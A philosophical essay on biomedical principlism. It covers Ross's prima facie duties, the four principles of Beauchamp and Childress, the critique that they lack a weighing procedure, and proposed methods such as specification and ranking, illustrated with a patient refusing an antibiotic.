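# Biomedical principlism as the moral foundation of medical machine ethics advisers

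## What are the four principles, and in what sense are they duties that can be overridden?

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics that reasons from four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979 and in its eighth edition by 2019. Two critics, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, coined the word "principlism" in 1990 to describe what they thought was wrong with the approach. Beauchamp and Childress later adopted the word without its critical meaning, as Annoni (2026) recounts in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

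A medical ethics adviser is a program that recommends an action in a medical dilemma and leaves the decision to a person. From 2005 on, the builders of several such programs, beginning with MedEthEx, used principlism as the moral basis for the programs' advice.

None of the four principles always outranks the others. Each is binding, but a stronger one can override it in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress took this idea from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who they said had influenced them more than any other recent writer on ethical theory.

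### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought neither theory fits what people believe when they reflect. Suppose a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose finds on the way that he could help the victims of an accident. He should stop and help, so the duty to keep promises does have exceptions, but he can see this without adding up the good on each side. He has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and here the duty to relieve distress is stronger.

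Ross used a numerical example to argue that the total amount of good an act produces does not alone determine whether it is right. Keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good. Breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom nobody has promised anything. If only the total counted, we would have to break the promise, and Ross doubted that anyone believes this. A defender of Moore can answer that broken promises damage general trust, so keeping the promise is worth 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y. Ross responded by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z, with z as small as one likes. After subtracting y for the lost trust, breaking the promise still produces z more good than keeping it, and it still seems wrong to break a promise for so little. The units were only illustrative, since Ross believed that good comes in definite amounts but not that anyone can measure them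 exactly.

In place of a single duty Ross listed seven, and did not claim that the list was complete:

- fidelity, or keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services one has received
- justice, by which he meant distributing happiness according to merit
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- nonmaleficence, or not injuring others

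Ross remarked that justice and self-improvement, like beneficence, fall under a general duty to produce good, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) attributes only five basic duties to him.

Ross called duties that can be overridden prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty when it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. Ross used "duty proper" for what a person ought to do all things considered, which depends on all of the act's morally significant features together. He compared this with gravity. A body tends to move towards each body that attracts it, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it at once.

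Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", which is misleading. It suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, but he meant a real feature of the situation that remains even when something else outweighs it. The man who rightly misses his appointment to help at the accident will feel some compunction, and he ought to make it up to his friend somehow. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that some philosophers therefore prefer the term *pro tanto*, "as far as this goes". Medical ethics has mostly kept the older phrase.

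Ross thought that general duties, such as the duty to keep promises, other things being equal, are as self-evident as the axioms of geometry, at least to a mature person who has thought about them. But a judgment about which duty is stronger in a particular conflict, he thought, is not self-evident and does not follow logically from the general duties. He compared it to judging a poem, where a reader may see exactly which lines are good and which are bad but still have no way to calculate how good the whole is. We can only study the situation as fully as possible until we form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing.

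Ross did think that some duties tend to outweigh others. Not harming people is generally more binding than doing them good, so it takes a large benefit to justify an injury. Promises, reparation and gratitude also carry extra weight. Beyond this, he thought no general rules were possible. He expected the objection that this leaves no principle for deciding between duties, and he answered that Moore's theory is no better off, because a follower of Moore who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has only an opinion about which is the greater good. That seems right, but it shows only that Moore's theory has the same gap and still leaves Ross without a principle for deciding.

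### From three principles to four

Ross wrote about morality in general. Scandals in research, above all the Tuskegee study, prompted the step into medicine. In that study, researchers left poor black men in the rural American South without effective treatment so they could observe the course of syphilis. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects. The commission held four days of discussion at the Belmont Conference Center in February 1976 and met monthly for nearly four years. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes the resulting *Belmont Report*, which dates from April 1979.

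The commission chose three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. Beneficence has two rules: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The commission tied respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of subjects. It acknowledged that the principles would not always resolve a particular problem beyond dispute.

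Smith notes in *Principled effects* that Beauchamp, a staff philosopher to the commission, helped write its report, and that Childress also worked on it. Their own book came out the same year and covered treatment as well as research. It had four principles because they took "do not harm" out of beneficence and made it a separate principle. Ross had also separated the two.

Beauchamp later explained the choice of these four principles. Nonmaleficence and beneficence come from doctors' long-held understanding of their work as protecting patients from harm and providing them with care. The older tradition gave much less weight to the patient's own choices. Thomas Percival, the English physician who wrote the first developed account of medical ethics in 1803, held that a patient loses his right to the truth when it might kill him. Justice and respect for autonomy were added to cover what that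 tradition had neglected. *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, which Beauchamp wrote in 1994, gives a short definition of each of the four.

Respect for autonomy means respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. It is why surgeons ask for consent before operating and why patients may refuse. But it can be hard to tell whether a refusal is autonomous. In *Re T*, an English case of 1992, a woman who had been in a car accident refused a blood transfusion. The Court of Appeal doubted whether she was fit to decide, whether the hospital staff had informed her properly, and whether the decision was hers or her mother's. It ruled that the doctors did not have to respect her refusal because she had been poorly informed. The judges treated capacity, sufficient information and freedom from outside control as necessary for an autonomous decision. Smith tentatively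 traces this test to Beauchamp and Childress.

Nonmaleficence means avoiding the causation of harm. A doctor who knows that a patient is severely allergic to penicillin must not prescribe it.

Beneficence covers providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs. Setting a broken leg and vaccinating a child against measles are both beneficent. Chemotherapy shows why balancing is part of the definition, since the drugs that shrink the tumour also make the patient ill.

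Justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. If two patients need the only free bed in an intensive care unit, it would be unjust to give it to one of them for being a friend of the hospital's director. It is less clear who should get the bed. The Belmont commissioners listed five accepted formulas for a fair distribution: equal shares, need, effort, contribution to society and merit. Ross had used "justice" to mean only distribution by merit.

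### Where harm ends and benefit begins

Nonmaleficence and beneficence are easy to confuse because both concern harm. Beauchamp and Childress limit nonmaleficence to not inflicting harm, and put preventing harm, removing harm and doing good under beneficence. Beauchamp's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, makes the same division. In it, nonmaleficence consists of negative prohibitions, and beneficence consists of positive requirements to act, including to prevent or remove possible harms.

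A nurse who injects the wrong drug violates nonmaleficence, while one who sees a colleague about to do so and keeps quiet violates beneficence. The patient may suffer the same injury in both cases, but the first nurse causes it and the second fails to prevent it.

Beauchamp and Childress treat avoiding harm and helping people as separate obligations. The Belmont Report puts both under one heading. Gert held that morality only forbids causing harm, and that helping people is an admirable ideal but not a duty, unless a professional role such as a doctor's makes it one.

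A duty of beneficence can still be strict. On one influential account, which Beauchamp sets out in the encyclopedia entry, a person is obliged to help when someone else risks a serious loss, the help is necessary to prevent it and likely to succeed, helping brings the helper no significant risk or burden, and the other person stands to gain more than the helper stands to lose. Moving a duty from nonmaleficence to beneficence therefore does not make it optional, though it may reduce its weight for anyone who agrees with Ross that the duty not to harm is generally more binding.

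### Why these principles should bind anyone

Ross thought his duties were self-evident. Beauchamp and Childress appeal instead to what they call the common morality, the norms they think all morally committed people share. It includes rules such as not stealing and caring for the young, and virtues such as gratitude. The four principles are the part they find most useful for medicine.

The first three editions of the book did not mention common morality. According to Annoni, it became the foundation in the fourth edition, in 1994, as an attempt to incorporate a central element of Gert's rival theory. The Belmont commissioners had described their principles only as "generally accepted in our cultural tradition". Beauchamp and Childress make the bolder claim that the common morality applies to everyone everywhere, even though people disagree about the exact scope of its norms.

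The appeal explains why a doctor in Lagos and a doctor in Oslo should both care whether a patient has consented, but not how much consent matters compared with saving a life. People who share a list of norms can rank them quite differently, and Beauchamp and Childress decline to supply a ranking. They hold that a principle which prevails in one situation may give way in another, or even in the same situation at a different time. They reject giving priority to respect for autonomy, although many readers assume it comes first and Raanan Gillon, who introduced the four principles to British doctors, has argued that it should be "first among equals".

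Beauchamp describes each principle as stronger than a rule of thumb but weaker than an absolute requirement. Each is a firm obligation that only a stronger conflicting obligation can override, so neither convenience nor a doctor's dislike of the patient is a sufficient reason to set it aside.

### The patient who refuses an antibiotic

A case from the work on MedEthEx illustrates this. A competent patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. In one version he refuses because of an irrational fear of medicines, and in the other because of a long-standing religious belief that forbids them. His physician can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind.

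Beneficence is an equally strong reason to try again in both versions. The patient could die without the drug, which is very likely to save him, and another conversation takes the physician little effort.

Nonmaleficence has much less bearing on this case than one might expect. If the patient dies, the infection kills him, and a physician who accepts his refusal has failed to prevent a harm but has not inflicted one. Under Beauchamp and Childress's distinction, the death therefore counts under beneficence. Nonmaleficence would matter more if the physician were considering holding the man down and injecting him. Listing the death as a violation of nonmaleficence departs from their distinction, and listing it under both principles counts it twice.

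Justice has no bearing on the case as it stands, because no other patient is competing for the drug.

The two versions differ only on the remaining principle, respect for autonomy. The religious patient's refusal expresses a conviction he has held for years, and respect for autonomy is a strong reason to accept it. By the test in *Re T*, the fearful patient's refusal looks autonomous too: he is competent, can have all the information he needs, and is under no pressure from anyone else. But the Belmont Report defines an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and *act* under the direction of that deliberation. A man who wants to live but is too afraid to swallow a pill arguably fails the second half of that definition. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's theory supports a similar conclusion. It treats a decision as autonomous when a person's desires agree with what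 that person wants to desire. Many people with an irrational fear would be glad to be rid of it, whereas the religious patient presumably does not want to be rid of his faith.

If the fearful patient's autonomy is diminished, respect for autonomy gives the physician less reason to accept his refusal, and trying again looks clearly right. The main difficulty in that version is deciding what autonomy is, which comes before weighing it against beneficence. In the religious version, respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal and beneficence is a reason to try again, both at close to full strength. Whichever principle prevails, the other still has force, as in Ross's example of the broken promise. A physician who accepts the refusal still has reason to regret the death and to offer whatever other care the patient will take, and one who tries again must still do so without deceiving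 or threatening him.

Beauchamp grants that there is "no escape from the exercise of judgment" in such conflicts, and compares ethics with law in this respect. Two physicians could therefore agree on every fact about the religious patient, and on which principle favours which option, and still disagree about whether to go back into his room. They would have no weighing procedure (a stated method for deciding which duty prevails) to settle their disagreement.

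## What is the objection that principlism has no weighing procedure?

Clouser and Gert thought the trouble with principlism went deeper than its failure to settle the two physicians' disagreement about the religious patient. Most later versions of the objection go back to their 1990 article, *A Critique of Principlism*. Clouser and Gert open it with a joke about converts to bioethics who chant the names of the principles like a mantra whenever they meet a dilemma. They then make three claims:

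- The principles do not guide action. Each is only a name for a group of considerations, some of them loosely related.
- The principles have no systematic relation to one another.
- Nobody can resolve the conflicts between the principles, because no single moral theory stands behind all four.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, a post on the BMJ's blog points out that even if ethicists settled what each principle requires, a doctor would still have to decide whether autonomy or beneficence should take priority.

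### Do the principles guide action?

Clouser and Gert compared the four principles with those of the great moral theories. Mill's principle of utility, that acts are right as far as they promote happiness, summarizes a whole theory, so someone who is unsure what the principle requires can work it out from the theory. A doctor who is unsure what respect for autonomy requires has no such theory to consult. Clouser and Gert wrote that the principles are at best "checklists naming issues worth remembering".

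Gert and Clouser later wrote a textbook with the physician Charles Culver in which they singled out justice as the worst example. The principle requires people to distribute things fairly but includes no account of fairness. For example, the Belmont commissioners' five formulas can each give the last free intensive care bed to a different patient. The three concluded that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

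That is too harsh, because principles do guide action when they agree with each other or when only one applies, and doctors have often ignored them. Percival allowed doctors to hide a dangerous truth from a patient and did not think he was overlooking anything. With a principle of respect for autonomy, he would have seen that he was. The Tuskegee researchers violated all the principles at once, and they too needed to be told what they were overlooking.

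For harder cases, Beauchamp and Childress concede in their eighth edition, as Annoni reports, that it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme from the principles until someone has interpreted and specified them (specification means narrowing a principle by adding who, what, when and how). But they add that no doctor starts from the bare principles. Doctors already have moral intuitions, the common morality, the law, their professional codes, and reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Annoni accepts this as an explanation of how the principles acquire content. But it does not explain why anyone should defer to that content, since a hospital that reads "justice" as "efficient use of beds" has also given the principle content.

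The concession also creates a problem. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) notes that Beauchamp describes the principles as flexible and incomplete, yet also says that a physician must give a child a life-saving blood transfusion over the objections of a parent who is a Jehovah's Witness. If the principles only classify considerations, they cannot require the transfusion. Beauchamp could answer that the principles require it only once they have been specified. That may be right, but the verdict then depends on whether they were specified well, and the parent would have specified them differently.

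### Four principles from four theories?

Clouser and Gert argued that the principles do not fit together because each comes from a different source: autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill, justice from Rawls and nonmaleficence from Gert himself. Since these theories contradict one another, they wrote, using the principles together is "tantamount to using two, three, or four conflicting moral theories to decide a case" (quoted in Dale 2023, an essay also called *A Critique of Principlism*). They called the result the "anthology syndrome", in which a student who has read extracts from several theories concludes that there are several moralities, all about equally good, and picks whichever suits the case.

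The history behind this claim is doubtful. Ross listed both beneficence and nonmaleficence without holding Mill's theory, and Beauchamp traced the pair to medical tradition. Even Gert, Culver and Clouser later described the Belmont principles as abstractions from the concerns of existing research guidelines. They granted that such abstractions let the commissioners agree when a more detailed account of morality would never have done so. A principle abstracted from guidelines on consent does not presuppose Kant's theory of rational agency, so it need not conflict with Mill's theory as Kant's does.

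Still, four principles drawn from medical practice might also have no systematic relation, and some defenders accept this. Braus reports that David DeGrazia holds that the principles need no such relation. B. Andrew Lustig published the first extended defence of principlism against these critics in 1992. He found neither the charge that the account is unsystematic nor the charge that it takes no side between moral theories compelling, although he admitted that its reliance on Ross's intuitionism was a problem.

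Beauchamp and Childress regard the mixture as a strength, because people who would never agree on a theory can use the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* notes that the people a clinical ethicist talks to usually have neither the time nor the inclination for philosophical theory, and that a member of a national commission soon finds that theory alone will not produce a consensus. An unsystematic list is therefore useful to a committee, but it does not help the committee when two items on the list conflict.

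### The argument from the missing theory

Clouser and Gert thought that without a theory to tie the principles together there could be "no unified guide to action". Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. In some cases two of the principles favour incompatible actions.
2. No principle always outranks the others, so the principles alone do not settle which action is right.
3. Only a single moral theory from which all the principles follow could settle it.
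4. Principlism has no such theory.
5. Therefore, in these cases, principlism cannot settle which action is right.

Beauchamp and Childress accept steps 1, 2 and 4. They say outright that they have not built a general ethical theory. So the argument depends on step 3.

Whether step 3 is true depends on what "settle" means. If it means ending the dispute, the step is false, because a court can rule and an ethics committee can vote. Beauchamp listed five things people appeal to when principles conflict: a further principle from outside, a procedure, an authority, balancing (judging which principle is stronger in the case) and specification. None of the five obviously needs a unified theory. Clouser and Gert would answer that a vote ends a dispute without showing that the majority was right. They must therefore mean that only a unified theory can settle a conflict *with good reasons*.

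That reading makes the step more plausible, but there are still two reasons to doubt it. One is that people seem to reason well about conflicts without a unified theory. Judges compare a new case with decided ones, and casuists (ethicists who reason from cases whose answers are already clear) do the same in medicine.

A unified theory may not be enough either, since Moore's, as Ross noted, still leaves some choices to opinion. Beauchamp (2003) remarks in *The Nature of Applied Ethics* that it is usually unclear how, or whether, general theories apply to controversial cases. He adds that applied ethics owed its early successes in the 1970s more to arguments about particular problems than to traditional theories.

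A weaker version of step 3 still holds, namely that resolving a conflict with good reasons takes something besides the four principles. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, review the 1990s debate and find that critics who wanted more theory and critics who wanted to start from cases agreed that sound judgment requires a further factor, whether a faculty or a procedure.

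Beauchamp says the further factor is judgment, which depends on character and moral insight. He denies that this makes decisions arbitrary, as long as the person deciding stays within the demands of the principles. But in the case of the religious patient, accepting the refusal and trying again are both within those demands, so a physician who chose between them by tossing a coin would meet Beauchamp's condition for a decision that isn't arbitrary.

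Ronald Green joined Gert and Clouser in answering Lustig's defence of principlism, and they repeated that accounts with several basic principles offer no systematic way to resolve conflicts. Lustig replied that such accounts are plausible and pointed to the conditions that Beauchamp and Childress place on overriding a principle, which they adapted from just war theory. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, argues that these conditions mostly test whether a doctor could avoid or reduce the conflict, and give no help if she cannot. If that is right, Lustig's answer does not help with the religious patient's case, where the conflict remains after the physician has tried to avoid it.

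Beauchamp (1995), in *Principlism and Its Alleged Competitors*, replied that the critics had overstated the disagreement. He considered casuistry, virtue ethics and Gert's theory, and concluded that they "seem much more like good friends than hostile rivals" (quoted in Spicer's *Introduction* to the same journal issue). This is reasonable for casuistry, since principles and settled cases can correct each other. But it does not answer Clouser, who argued later in the same issue that the principles lack a theory to coordinate them and that Gert's theory supplies one. By then, Beauchamp and Childress had adopted Gert's idea of a common morality but not the procedure that went with it.

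### Gert's rules and the test of publicity

Gert began developing his theory in 1966, more than ten years before *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* appeared. He, Clouser and Culver applied it to medicine in a 1997 book, which they revised in 2006. They treat morality as a public system, meaning that everyone it applies to already knows what it prohibits, requires and encourages.

The system has moral rules, moral ideals and a procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule. The rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", prohibit causing harm. Everyone can obey them all the time and towards everyone, and a person who breaks one without an adequate reason is liable to punishment. Preventing and relieving harm is an ideal rather than a rule, because nobody can do it for everyone at once.

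The procedure has two steps. The first is to describe the case using only its morally relevant features, in terms that every moral agent could understand and without including beliefs that only some people hold. The second is to ask what would follow if everyone knew that breaking the rule was allowed in cases that fit that description. The violation is strongly justified if all impartial, rational people would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they disagree.

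If the physician told the religious patient that the antibiotic was a vitamin, that would break the rule against deception. The act would be described roughly as "a doctor deceives a competent adult, against his settled convictions, to save his life". The description should leave out the physician's opinion that the religion is false. If everyone knew that doctors were allowed to do this, patients with unusual convictions might avoid hospitals, and no patient could trust what a doctor said about a pill. Few impartial people seem likely to choose that, so the procedure produces both an answer and a reason for it.

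But the physician was asking whether to accept the refusal or try again. An honest conversation that the patient is free to end breaks no moral rule, so there is no violation to apply the procedure to. Whether the physician must try again depends on what doctors owe their patients.

Gert's distinction between rules and ideals does not help her much either, though it might seem to offer a partial ranking in which duties not to harm normally come before encouragements to help. Beauchamp and Childress attack the distinction by quoting Gert's admission that a person must help when "a child collapses in your arms". Annoni replies that Beauchamp and Childress generalise too freely from the single exception in Gert's system, which Gert allowed because the burden of helping is so small and the benefit so great. In medicine, however, Beauchamp and Childress do not need the exception. Gert and his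 co-authors concede that health workers have special duties to help, which Annoni argues undermines their own complaint about beneficence. A physician therefore has duties both to treat and not to coerce, and these can still conflict.

Even where the procedure applies, people may rank the harms differently. For example, the physician may want to hold down the patient with an irrational fear of medicines and inject him. Some impartial people would allow this publicly, because they would want to be rescued from their own phobia. Others would fear doctors with that power more than the phobia. The procedure then classifies the injection as controversial, and the physician still has to decide whether to give it.

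The critics accept this result. In *Morality*, Gert (2005) presents morality as an informal system that limits the acceptable options without giving a unique answer to every question. Gert, Culver and Clouser say that any theory on which every moral disagreement can be resolved is false. They seem right, but then they cannot fault principlism merely for leaving the religious patient's case open.

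In Lustig's account of the exchange, Green, Gert and Clouser had held that apparent differences in moral judgment always result from disagreements about facts. By 2006 Gert and his co-authors had come to count differences in how people rank values as another cause. Lustig also thought the theory was seriously incomplete and could not reach coherent conclusions about euthanasia or about paternalism, which is the subject of the antibiotic case.

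So Gert's system resolves the hardest conflicts no better than principlism does. Its advantage is that it contains a test that a decision can fail. A physician fails this test if she is willing to lie to her patient but unwilling for everyone to know that doctors may lie in such cases.

### No ranking, no method, no check

People who say that principlism has no weighing procedure may mean that it does not rank the principles, that it gives no method for reaching a decision, or that it offers no way to tell a good balance from a rationalisation. These are different complaints, because it is possible to have one of the three things without another. A coin toss, for example, is a method without a ranking, and it provides no check on the result. An editor can often tell a good translation from a bad one without having a method for producing good ones.

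Principlism does not rank its principles, but its defenders mostly do not regard this as a fault. Gillon, whom Braus quotes, calls the lack of a universal way of prioritising the principles "a major advantage". One reason is that putting autonomy first would impose an Anglo-American preference on cultures that care more about family and community.

If autonomy always came first, the physician would accept the religious patient's refusal at once, without needing to ask how likely the drug was to save him or whether another conversation would harm him. Without a ranking, she has no quick answer and must consider these questions, which she probably should do anyway. An unofficial ranking may still emerge. Heuser and colleagues cite Søren Holm's argument that specification and balancing can let autonomy dominate the other principles in practice.

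**No method.** The complaint here is that principlism gives no steps for getting from the facts of a case to a decision. The physician may know that neither principle automatically wins and still not know what to do next, whom to consult, or when she has thought about it enough. A hospital can fill much of this gap without a ranking or a unified theory. It might require her to check that the patient understands the prognosis, offer him a talk with someone from his own faith, and take any remaining disagreement to an ethics committee. But the committee's members must still weigh autonomy against beneficence when they vote, and the hospital's procedure does not specify how.

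The complaint is that principlism gives no way to tell a doctor who has weighed the considerations honestly from one who prefers an option for bad reasons and then finds a principle that supports it. Dale imagines a doctor who does much the same with whole theories. The doctor's intuition favours the worse of two options, and Kantian ethics conflicts with that intuition, so the doctor cites utilitarianism.

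Tomlinson makes this objection by examining how Beauchamp and Childress balance principles. In one of their examples, a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient will probably die unless she stays at the hospital. They say that the patient's life is a good and sufficient reason to break the promise. It is, but Tomlinson points out that this only names the winning consideration without explaining why a life outweighs a promise. This case is clear enough that nobody needs the explanation, but a disputed case does require one, and there balancing "marks the end of reasoned justification".

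Two of his other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a patient asks for the results of a spinal test, and the physician temporarily withholds an inconclusive but worrying finding to spare the patient distress. Beauchamp and Childress say that this seems justified to them, which puts beneficence ahead of autonomy. In the other, Larry McAfee, a quadriplegic man who depended on a ventilator, wanted to disconnect it and die. They endorse a Georgia court's ruling in his favour, which puts autonomy first. Yet they also say that overriding a patient's choice becomes easier to justify as the risk of irreversible harm increases, and McAfee's death would have been irreversible. They do not explain why his case is different. McAfee later changed his mind, after disability groups offered him alternatives to the institutions he had been living in.

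Tomlinson concludes that such judgments are intuitions for which nobody can give reasons, but the examples do not support so strong a conclusion. Beauchamp and Childress could have said that withholding a test result for a few days is a small interference, while keeping a man on a ventilator against his will for years is an enormous one. This reason explains why autonomy counted for more in McAfee's case, but it does not establish how large an interference has to be before it outweighs a life.

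*Principlism's Balancing Act* (Shea, 2020) argues instead that principlism lacks an account of what is good and bad for people, and that nobody can specify or balance the principles without one. For example, how much good the antibiotic would do the religious patient depends on whether dying would be worse for him than breaking his religion's law. The physician thinks it would be, but the patient may disagree.

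Annoni thinks principlism lacks a standard of impartiality. A physician who decides whether to override a patient's wishes is advocate, arbiter and judge in her own case. Beauchamp and Childress say specification must proceed from an impartial standpoint but do not define impartiality. Annoni argues that they cannot define it without adopting at least a minimal moral theory, and they refuse to start from one. They could instead ground everything in agreement among the people concerned, but those people might then agree to drop the four principles. Reflective equilibrium does not solve the problem, because doctors who compare their judgments mainly with one another's may only entrench their shared biases.

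The diagnosis is convincing, but Annoni's further claim that the deficiency is a "structural impossibility" seems too strong. Beauchamp and Childress could borrow Gert's test of publicity, as they borrowed his common morality, without accepting the rest of his system.

Without a check, two physicians can respond differently to the religious patient's refusal and each justify the response with a principle. One, at the end of a long shift, accepts the refusal and writes in the notes that she respected the patient's autonomy. Another, who cannot bear to lose patients, goes back into the room three times and writes that he acted out of beneficence. Both principles do apply. A colleague who reads the notes can check the facts and confirm that the patient was competent, but cannot tell whether each physician acted because of the principle or because of something like tiredness.

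The colleague could ask the first physician whether she would have accepted the refusal at nine in the morning, and whether she would want it publicly known that doctors accept refusals on these grounds. These questions would reveal some rationalisations, but they would not detect a physician who gives up on every patient equally early, at any hour, and is content for everyone to know it.

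## How have philosophers proposed to settle conflicts between the principles?

If both physicians had to follow the same procedure, their colleague could check whether they had followed it. Philosophers have proposed several procedures, most of them in the decade after Clouser and Gert's criticism of principlism. Some philosophers rewrite the principles so that they no longer conflict. Others specify when one principle may override another, or rank the principles in advance, and casuists argue from settled cases. All of these procedures require judgment at some step, and they differ mainly in where that step comes.

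### Specification

Henry Richardson proposed specification in 1990. He thought that balancing was arbitrary and that nobody could simply deduce an answer from a principle as general as "do no harm". When general norms conflict in a case, the person deciding adds clauses to them, saying who must do what, to whom, when, how and why, until they no longer conflict. The resulting narrower norms also apply to similar cases later. Once people have specified their norms well enough, Richardson wrote, "it will be sufficiently obvious what ought to be done" (quoted in Furlan).

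Beauchamp discussed a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion for their child. He narrowed the norm of respecting parents' refusals to exclude those that amount to abuse or neglect, or that violate a right of the child. If this refusal is neglect, the norm no longer protects it, and the doctor can give the transfusion without breaking any norm.

Richardson set three tests for a genuine specification:

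- Any act that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, if we read both as having no exceptions.
- The added clauses must have content of their own. It is not enough to rearrange the norm's logic or tack on an exception.
- The clauses must be relevant to the norm they narrow.

DeMarco and Ford (2006) remark in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* that Beauchamp's rule about parents seems to fail the second test. They illustrate the first test with another of Beauchamp and Childress's rules, which requires doctors to follow a patient's advance directive (a document saying what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide) whenever it is clear and relevant. But a patient may change her mind and then lose the capacity to decide before she has changed the document. A doctor who then follows the directive obeys the rule without respecting her autonomy. Rewording the rule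 as "respect autonomy by following the directive" repairs it, but then the doctor must first work out whether following the directive would respect her autonomy, which the rule was meant to settle.

Richardson's medical example concerns a severely malformed newborn whose parents ask the staff to withhold food and water. Three norms conflict: do not deliberately kill, respect parents' reasonable choices, and benefit the people in your care. Richardson narrowed the norm against killing so that it covers only human beings who are self-conscious, or who could become self-conscious and would not be better off dead. He narrowed the norm about parents so that it covers only choices that respect the child's rights. DeMarco and Ford object that he gives almost no reasons for the first change, and that deciding whether a child would be better off dead requires balancing. The second change gives the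 child's rights priority in every case, but it is unclear which rights a newborn has, such as whether it has a right to surgery.

The same difficulty arises whenever two norms conflict. Narrowing either one removes the conflict, so somebody has to choose which one gives way. Robert Veatch complained that people who specify principles seem to assume a ranking of them within limited domains. Richardson's answer was to choose the specification that fits best with the other norms one accepts on reflection. This test excludes a norm that a physician would reject in her next case, but it does not settle a disagreement between two physicians who each have a coherent set of convictions.

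In a later book, Richardson gave the choice to the moral community. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes three steps. First, two people work out together how to respect a right that one holds against the other but whose content is unclear. Wider society then accepts their solution, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it. A profession might arrive at its rules on consent in roughly this way, but the process is too slow for a physician treating a dying patient.

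David DeGrazia brought specification into the debate about the four principles in 1992, under the name "specified principlism". He called it the most promising model but said it needed development, and he suggested merging specification with balancing. Beauchamp and Childress adopted specification in their fourth edition but kept balancing as a separate step for the conflicts that remain. Brendan Shea explains in *The "Four Principles" at 40* (2019) that, on their view, even a fully specified norm holds only prima facie, meaning another norm can override it.

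### The conditions for overriding a principle

For the conflicts that remain, Beauchamp and Childress list conditions that are supposed to make balancing less intuitive. Tomlinson quotes the five in the fourth edition. Put simply, an agent may infringe one norm for the sake of another only if:

1. she has better reasons to act on the overriding norm than on the one she infringes
2. the infringement has a realistic chance of achieving its aim
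3. no morally preferable alternative exists
4. the infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim
5. she tries to minimise its bad effects

Later editions add a sixth condition, that she treat everyone affected impartially.

The five conditions are meant to determine whether a proposed infringement of a norm is permitted. Tomlinson considers the first circular, because anyone who knows which norm has the better reasons behind it has already done the balancing. He thinks the other four only help to avoid or reduce the conflict, since an infringement that achieves nothing or goes further than necessary is wrong whichever norm matters more.

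He illustrates this with Beauchamp and Childress's argument against laws in several American states that once required an HIV test before marriage. The tests found few infections that voluntary methods could not have found more efficiently, and nobody had shown that the tests prevented any. Counselling with voluntary testing protected spouses and future children better. Beauchamp and Childress could therefore reject the laws without deciding whether protecting spouses matters more than autonomy.

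Tomlinson means this as a criticism, but it seems to be a good result. The states got a reasoned answer to a real policy question without anyone having to weigh anything. Many conflicts in hospitals would probably also go away if somebody looked hard enough for an alternative. But when there is no alternative, only the first condition is left, and it just restates the question.

### Veatch's ranking of two groups

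In a lexical ranking, a higher principle always takes priority over a lower one, however much is at stake under the lower one. Tristram Engelhardt, for example, ranks autonomy above beneficence in this way. Spicer summarises a proposal Veatch made in 1995 to combine ranking with balancing. Veatch sorts the principles into those that concern consequences and those that do not. Of the usual four, beneficence and nonmaleficence belong to the first group, and justice and respect for autonomy to the second. The second group also includes other principles from Veatch's own list, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. The person deciding balances the principles within each group and then compares the two results. The second group's result always takes priority, so consequences affect the choice only where that group leaves it open.

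With this ranking, nobody has to weigh a patient's right to refuse treatment against the value of his life. But conflicts between principles in the same group still require judgment. For example, the ranking doesn't settle the conflict between autonomy and justice when a patient insists on keeping an intensive care bed that someone else needs more. Balancing benefits against harms also requires an account of what is good for people, which principlism lacks, according to *Principlism's Balancing Act*.

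Veatch's ranking has awkward results when a patient's choice endangers others. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a man who has taken an HIV test and does not want to know the result, which his physician knows is positive. If he remains ignorant, he may infect his partners. Beauchamp and Childress think the physician may tell him because of the possible consequences. Veatch's ranking does not allow that reason to override the man's autonomy, but it does allow the physician to argue that the partners have a right to decide which risks they run. This argument is reasonable, but if a physician can avoid the ranking by restating a worry about harm as a claim about rights, it is hard to see what would stop her from doing so every time.

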